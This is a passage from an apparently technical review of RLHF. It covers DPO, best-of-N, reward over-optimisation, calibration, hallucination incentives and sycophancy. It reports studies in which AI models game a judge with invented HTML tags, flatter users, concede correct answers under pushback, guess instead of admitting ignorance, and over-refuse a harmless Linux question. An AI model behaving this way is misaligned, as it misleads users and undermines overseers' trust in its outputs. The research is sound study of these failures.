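Bai and colleagues found in experiments that average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not explain this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the relation holds exactly at the optimum when the starting policy's rewards follow a normal distribution. The gain is then σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

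### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and β ln Z is the same for both, so it cancels. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B becomes the logistic function of

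β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

Training can therefore adjust the policy until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. In the example, the gap in reward can be recovered from the change in the policy's probabilities. At β = 0.25, the flattering answer has gone from 20% to 80%, a log ratio of 1.39, and the plain answer from 50% to 3.7%, a log ratio of −2.61. The difference between the log ratios is 4, and multiplying it by β gives 1, the original gap in reward.

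Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger adjustment when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher. DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same optimum if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited, and the network can represent any policy. With limited data they can differ considerably, because standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps generating and scoring new ones.

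DPO still has a learned reward, expressed as a ratio of probabilities, and that reward can be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-trained policies also get worse when they move too far from the starting model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' answers.

### Picking the best of several answers

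Best-of-N draws N answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. In the example, it returns the flattering answer whenever that answer is among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N. This is 36% for N = 2 and 83% for N = 8, close to the optima at β = 1 and β = 0.25.

When there are many possible answers and no tied scores, best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this exact reweighting. At N = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer almost never appears.

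Best-of-N depends only on how the reward ranks the answers. If the flattering answer scored 10 instead of 1, its share under best-of-N would not change, but its share under the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 would rise from 35% to over 99.9%. Best-of-N is also limited in how far it can move from the starting policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

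### Where real training departs from the ideal

The optimum treats each prompt separately, as if training could directly set the probability of every answer. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that suits one prompt also affects others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) makes this point about its own method. Reinforcement learning also learns only from answers that the policy generates, so if a brilliant answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of being generated, it will probably never appear in training.

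Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the shortfall on two tasks, safety and summarisation. They used samples from the starting policy to estimate the highest average reward achievable at each KL divergence, then compared real methods with that limit. Best-of-N came close. PPO and DPO fell well short, as did group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. These three methods moved the policy further than necessary for the reward they gained, so part of the change in a trained model's behaviour did not increase its reward.

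The penalty may also do less than the formula suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty affected quality much as stopping training early did. It raised the learned reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve quality. They warned that this might depend on their settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) took the result as a sign that explicit penalties often change little in practice.

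Newer evidence is more favourable to the penalty when the reward is learned. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty and stopped both runs early. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to a set of reference answers 53% of the time with the penalty and 44% without it. They also report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and OLMo, two recent families of open models, dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer.

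Some developers repeatedly replace the reference point π₀ with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, i such rounds with the same reward have the same optimum as one round with the penalty weight β divided by i. In the three-answer example, four rounds at β = 1 would bring the probability of the flattering answer to 80%, even though each round looks cautious by itself.

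### When more reward makes answers worse

Over-optimisation means that the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the three-answer example, suppose the developers mainly want the detailed correct answer. As the penalty weakens, that answer's share first rises from 30% to 32%, then falls to 16%. An answer gains share only while its reward is above the policy's current average, and the flattering answer soon raises that average above the detailed answer's reward of 0.5.

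Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy may score well on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the score itself.

Measuring the effect with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model. Their experiment, published in 2022, is still the standard design:

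1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard, and its scores counted as true quality.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices.
4. They optimised a policy against a smaller model, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

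The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the errors reduce it later. The curve for best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The decline is slower for reinforcement learning, where the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning curve does not hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

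Larger reward models had a smaller b. For best-of-N, if a is held fixed, halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

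Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, a reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error alone would not cause a decline. If the learned reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, half of any increase in the learned reward would be real improvement, and quality would keep rising.

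The gold model has perfectly consistent preferences, and it is the same kind of network as the models that learn from it. In the terms used here, the experiment measures the gap between approval and the learned reward, but not the gap between approval and the intended goal. Human comparisons provide some similar evidence. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy trained against one reward model scored higher on both at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains no longer carried over to the other.

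One remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add b × d × ln k to the gold score, if the constants stayed the same in every round. Each further round therefore adds less. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also reports diminishing gains from retraining. It describes over-optimisation in RLHF, DPO and best-of-N.

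### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that staying close to the starting policy can fail completely as a safeguard against errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme errors can be too common for the safeguard to work.

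The KL divergence depends on how often the policy gives an answer as well as on how unusual the answer is. Raising the probability of some set of answers from q to p, where p is small but much larger than q, gives a divergence of about p ln(p/q). A policy can therefore keep the divergence small by leaving nearly all its behaviour unchanged and only occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high score. The table compares a heavy-tailed reward, for which the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, with a light-tailed one, for which it is e^(−x).

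| Type of reward | Score the rare answers exceed | New chance of such an answer | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | at least 10 | 0.15 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | at least 10 | 0.0003 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | about 10 | 9.9 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 10 | 10 |

With heavy tails, the same gain in reward incurs a smaller penalty for departing from the original model as the rare answers become more extreme, and this penalty approaches zero. If the extreme scores are errors, users gain nothing, because the policy almost always behaves as it did before training. With light tails, the penalty stays near 10.

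Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Light tails and independence both matter. Suppose the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but they depend on quality, and nearly all of the very highest scores will belong to mediocre answers.

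To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search every possible string, but the catastrophic case seems unlikely in these models.

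Kwa and colleagues suggest that the curves in Gao and colleagues' work peak and then decline because the errors in the learned reward were not independent of quality, and the features it wrongly rewarded also made the answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF. Even if a heavy-tailed reward allows a disastrous policy, training may never find it, and limiting the range of the reward would rule out this particular failure.

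### Newer models and robust objectives

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They conclude that the best achievable quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

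The theory behind this treats answers as random draws from a normal distribution of quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data cannot help a policy find anything better than the best of those. The best of many normal draws improves roughly with the square root of ln M, which rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The KL divergence worth allowing also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

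The predicted curve fitted the results closely for every model size, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. These tests used best-of-N and direct reweighting of sampled answers, and did not involve training a policy or collecting human preferences.

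Another line of work changes the objective to allow for errors in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume that small changes to an answer rarely change its real quality much, so a sharp peak in the reward is likely to be a mistake. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training away from places where the average reward changes steeply with the model's weights. They tested it on school mathematics problems, scoring answers with either a fixed rule or a small language model given the correct solution. The table gives the true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

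| Training | Reward from a fixed rule | Reward from a language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no KL penalty, the policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. In experiments with this judge, policies added excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. The KL penalty prevented the collapse. With the fixed rule, the penalty made little difference to this policy and lowered a smaller policy's accuracy from 52% to 44%, which helps explain why some developers leave it out for such tasks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour errors spread evenly over many answers. A general preference for flattery might well be such an error.

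Wang and colleagues instead consider a set of reward models close to the learned one. The traditional robust approach is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable model in the set, but this can be so conservative that the policy hardly improves. Wang and colleagues' method minimises regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy under the same reward model. In their tests, the peak gold score was 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with the traditional robust approach.

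If the reward model's errors on the three answers can total up to one point, their formula gives the flattering answer 75% of the time and the detailed correct one 25%, which minimises worst-case regret. With neither this allowance for error nor a KL penalty, the policy would always give the flattering answer. Dividing the probability this way is sensible, but the method still favours the wrong answer because its inputs don't show which score is mistaken.

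Averaging several reward models has a similar limitation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble leads to the same policy as the ideal reward if the models' errors cancel out on average. But averaging does not remove errors that the models share, such as a bias towards long answers learned from raters. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small set of answers with gold scores to decide how much weight to give each of several models. This can correct a shared error if the gold scores do not contain it too.

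### High scores and useful answers

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes a wider problem, which it calls objective mismatch. Developers judge the finished policy by separate tests or users' responses, and a high learned reward does not mathematically guarantee good results on either.

Lambert and Calandra trace the mismatch to three common assumptions: that a policy is improving as long as its reward is rising, that the available tests reflect how people will use the policy, and that a reward model which predicts choices well is also a suitable target for optimisation. The third is doubtful even on ordinary data, where reward models typically agree with raters on only 60% to 75% of unseen comparisons. A model's accuracy on pairs of typical answers is also weak evidence of how well it scores the unusual answers that optimisation finds. Developers often use extra computation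 to look for stable runs in which the reward keeps rising, and this can make the mismatch worse.

DPO defines the reward in terms of the policy, which removes one possible mismatch between them. But the comparisons it trains on may still differ from what users want, and fitting them better may not produce more useful answers.

Lambert and Calandra's best-known example is the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. When asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, it refused on the grounds that killing is wrong. People often attributed such behaviour to "too much RLHF". In his later chapter, Lambert considers that explanation inaccurate, because the developers' guidelines for the training data had set the balance between safety and helpfulness, and the instructions given to the deployed model also contributed.

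## How much helpfulness and honesty the training delivers

Developers try to stop training before over-optimisation sets in, while more reward still means better answers. Within that range, RLHF has made models far more useful to the people who judged them and, in most tests, more truthful. But post-trained models' confidence in their answers is often higher than their accuracy justifies.

### How people rated InstructGPT

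In the classic test, from 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture, and asked contractors to compare their answers with GPT-3's. The prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

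Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which suggests that the original group wasn't just rewarding its own taste. The results were also much the same on prompts written for GPT-3, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This comparison matters because the other prompts had been written for earlier versions of InstructGPT and might have favoured it. Both groups were judging answers to other people's requests and had to guess what the customer wanted, so the percentages measure raters' approval, which may differ from the customers' own.

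Contractors also found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, in tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising an article. It was also better at obeying explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. But it still made simple mistakes. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories.

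These results apply to the models in the paper. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that two InstructGPT models OpenAI offered to customers were trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method, apparently not RLHF. Outside studies of those two models are therefore weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem.

### What the preferences added

A good prompt achieves some of this without training. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the best text they found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons instead of 85%. Raters generally ranked the imitation-trained model above prompted GPT-3. InstructGPT still beat the largest imitation-trained model 73% of the time, so the preference stage made a large difference of its own.

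The choice of examples to imitate also matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a public collection of language tasks, either FLAN or T0. The FLAN version won 30% of comparisons with the model that had imitated the contractors' answers, and the T0 version won 27%. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while more than half of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

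The comparison between imitation and preferences is not entirely fair, because reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as imitation training and used a further set of human judgements. More demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

Automatic tests compare the training stages in more detail. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which test for popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. The final column is for the version called InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning also included some ordinary text prediction.

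| Test | GPT-3 | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2, F1 score) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English translation (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

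Imitation nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative, so most of its gain came from answers that avoided falsehood by saying little. Reinforcement learning produced the big rise in answers that were both true and informative. However, the smallest InstructGPT gave slightly fewer true answers than GPT-3 of the same size.

The last two rows show what Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on tasks outside the preference training. Reinforcement learning lowered the largest model's scores by almost 18 points on reading comprehension and 13 on translation. Mixing in text prediction reversed all of the reading comprehension loss and most of the translation loss. Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even 100 times the usual weight failed to restore the lost abilities,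 and the learned reward fell sharply. The penalty discourages all departures from the imitation model, whereas text prediction directly trains the abilities the policy was losing.

Recent evidence that isolates the effect of a preference stage is scarcer. The Apertus 1.5 experiments described earlier suggest that training on comparisons, made in that case by an AI judge, still improves a modern imitation-trained model. But they tested only how well the model follows explicit instructions, which is a narrow part of helpfulness.

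### Truthful answers and admitted ignorance

Honesty is harder to measure than helpfulness. Strictly, it requires comparing what a model asserts with what it believes, and Ouyang and colleagues had no way to read GPT-3's beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead. A fuller test of honest behaviour would cover three things:

- whether the model's statements are true;
- whether its confidence matches its accuracy;
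- whether it admits when it does not know.

A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would often deny knowledge it had.

InstructGPT's developers tested whether their models would admit ignorance by adding an instruction to the TruthfulQA prompt to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With this instruction, untrue answers from the largest model trained by reinforcement learning alone fell from 24.5% to 5.6%, but true and informative answers also fell, from 75% to 59%. The instruction had much less effect on GPT-3, which still gave untrue answers 56% of the time. In the version with text prediction mixed into the training, untrue answers rose from 29% to 39%, for no obvious reason.

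### Confidence before and after training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with better results on measures of factuality. But charts in the same report, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

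A model's confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is one letter. Open questions are harder, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

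Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Most of the comparisons cannot show which stage of post-training caused this, but the Zephyr models, built on the base model Mistral 7B, allow the stages to be compared. One version was trained only by imitation, and another was also trained on preferences with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the imitation version did better. This is good evidence that the preference stage harms calibration, though it comes from a single family of models, and DPO may not behave exactly like reinforcement learning.

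Nakkiran and colleagues explain the pattern through the training loss. Suppose a model gives its answers 70% probability on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would lower its loss on text like its training data, and next-token training tends to make such easy improvements. Imitation training also makes this correction because it uses the same loss, but preference training uses a different objective and does not correct the model in this way.

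The formula for the optimal policy shows that training makes a model overconfident when it strengthens the model's preference for some answers without a matching gain in knowledge. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer to each of a set of questions 60% of the time, and the favourite is right on 60% of them. If the reward model scores the favourite 0.5 higher than the only alternative, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 gives the favourite 92% of the time, but the favourite is still right on only 60% of the questions. If the reward model had instead preferred whichever answer was correct, accuracy would have risen too.

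Long reasoning, like preference training, can disturb calibration. Text prediction corrects calibration only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely each answer is, and long reasoning makes that difficult. Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave other answers. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on one set of mathematics problems and overconfident on a harder one.

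All these experiments measure confidence by how often a model repeats an answer. Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty also covers what a model says about its confidence, which can differ from that measure. For example, a model could give 50 different dates for the same event and sound certain of each one.

### Why a guess can beat "I don't know"

Some false answers come from text prediction itself. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model which matches its training text well must make mistakes about arbitrary facts, even if the text contains no errors. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An assistant could avoid these mistakes by saying that it does not know. Yet the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 gave three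 different wrong dates in three attempts when the researchers asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.

They attribute such answers largely to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever p is above zero.

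Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and would guess the rest correctly a quarter of the time. If one answers "I don't know" to the rest, it scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 70 but gives 30 false answers. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the one that guesses. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

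Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is confident enough. At t = 0.75, each mistake deducts three points. The model that guesses now gains 70 points for its correct answers and loses 90 for its mistakes, for a total of −20, while the one that abstains when unsure still scores 60. Announcing the threshold matters because a model otherwise has no way to determine how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring added to the main benchmarks, because a separate test of hallucination would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

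The arithmetic is certain. The claim that benchmark scoring makes hallucination persist is less certain, because the paper does not compare models trained under the two scoring rules. Benchmarks also usually affect a model indirectly, through developers' decisions about what to train and release. But an automatically checked reward given only for correct answers puts the same incentive directly into training.

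With human comparisons, the incentive depends on the raters. A rater who can't check a birthday may well prefer a specific date to an admission of ignorance. OpenAI instructed its contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When it was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Preference training can therefore produce too much caution or too little, depending on which kind of answer raters prefer or are told to reward.

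### Forecasts by base and instruction-tuned models

Forecasting is a useful test of confidence because a good forecast includes how wrong it might be. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to continue series of numbers and give a range of likely values. They scored the whole range against the outcome, so a forecaster scores worse for putting substantial probability on values far from it.

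One experiment compared how well base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, forecast 100 simulated epidemics. In each epidemic, infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. At the longest horizon, 210 steps ahead, post-training made the forecasts worse at both sizes, multiplying the error by ten or more on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. It caused no such increase in error on series that grew in a straight line without a crash.

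In the wider study of about 30 models, the more capable ones also tended to do worse on series of this kind. They raised the top of their range to follow the exponential growth but left the bottom roughly where it was. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no predictions about whether the outcome would pass a given threshold, the more capable models looked better. This is because a forecast that is too high by a factor of a million then counts the same as one that is slightly too high. A developer who tests calibration only with yes-or-no questions could therefore miss this kind of overconfidence.

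Merrill and colleagues warn that the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models reflects all of post-training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The design also favours caution, because every simulated epidemic eventually declined and a model that predicted continued growth was bound to do badly. The DPO result from Zephyr makes preference training a plausible contributor, but settling the question would require the same forecasts from a version of Llama saved after imitation training and before any preference training.

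### When the aims conflict

People may like an assistant for qualities, such as warmth, that make it less accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This matters for RLHF to the extent that raters or AI judges reward warmth. A developer who wants a friendlier assistant should at least measure accuracy separately, because a general preference score could rise while accuracy falls.

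Helpfulness conflicted measurably with harmlessness in tests of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the openings of passages and different instructions for continuing them, and an automatic system scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | After imitation | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
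| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and considerably more toxic when asked to be biased, because its training had made it more obedient. This followed from the researchers' decision to have raters put helpfulness to the user first when making the judgements on which the reward was based. In the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, as "what we really care about".

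In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) object to the three aims themselves. They accept that feedback training has improved language models in various ways, but consider it "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. They point out that Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Some instructions also reduced harmlessness to choosing the less harmful answer, which can reward a harmful answer if the other is worse. And helping one person may hurt another, so "helpful" means little until someone specifies who should benefit.

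The vagueness does not make the judgements arbitrary. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time, and contractors who had no part in its training agreed 77% of the time. Guessing between two answers would give 50% agreement. Relative judgements can also produce answers that are good in absolute terms if the candidates include a good one. For example, when one of two answers is a sensible refusal, choosing the less harmful one rewards the refusal. The objection is stronger when every candidate is bad, because the reward model then learns only which is least bad, not what a good answer looks like.

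Conflict between the aims is harder to address. Developers can have raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which avoids the mixed instructions of HH-RLHF and, as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues agree, gives a more focused assessment of helpfulness. But developers must still decide how to trade one score against the other, and they cannot determine this from comparisons made under separate instructions.

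On honesty, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that language models lack the introspection needed to report their own uncertainty. A model may write "I'm not sure" merely because those words are likely in that context. Results from Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong. How often a base model repeats an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is right. With a little extra training, several base models could also predict the distribution of their own direct answers before giving them. So models do contain some information about their uncertainty. RLHF can reward a model for expressing it only if the raters, or whatever replaces them, can tell justified doubt from habitual hedging.

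## When agreement earns more reward than correction

An assistant is sycophantic when it endorses something false or unsound that the user believes or wants to hear. It may confirm a wrong calculation, praise a weak argument because the user likes it, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects. Many people suspect that RLHF encourages sycophancy, since it rewards what people like and people like agreement. But raters also like accuracy, so whether RLHF encourages sycophancy depends on which of the two earns more reward on a given prompt.

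### Claude 2 and its reward model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". Although these models are long out of date, the study still matters because the researchers could also examine human comparisons and a reward model that Anthropic had used in training, which outsiders can rarely do.

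*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more assertive than the other. A statistical model then predicted raters' choices from these features alone. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held fixed, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to favour more truthful answers.

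In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated cases where the user deserved agreement from cases where the user needed correcting. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. These were HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

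| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only slightly favoured the more agreeable answer, and often where agreement was right. When users made valid factual claims, for example, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. This weakens the claim that raters simply teach models to flatter, although the Arena result for invalid moral claims is a serious exception. Even when agreement is warranted, rewarding it can also lead a model to agree with users who are wrong. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can learn to favour agreement in general.

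Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising a policy against the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to follow a user's wrong hint or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about poems and to bias its feedback towards the user's tastes. Optimising against the same reward model could therefore reduce or increase the same behaviour, depending on the starting policy, the prompts and the method of optimisation.

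Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so text prediction and imitation training had probably contributed. But if the reward model had strongly favoured correction, reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy, and it did not. Inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation made the reward model less sycophantic. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than with the original.

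A further experiment compared answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This was a severe test, since each endorsement was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. The experiment shows how a very capable sycophant might fare, but it is weaker evidence about everyday answers.

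### What decides the direction

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation makes sycophancy more common. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. The average of A under a policy is then the share of its answers that agree. For the optimal policy at penalty weight β, the change in this share is

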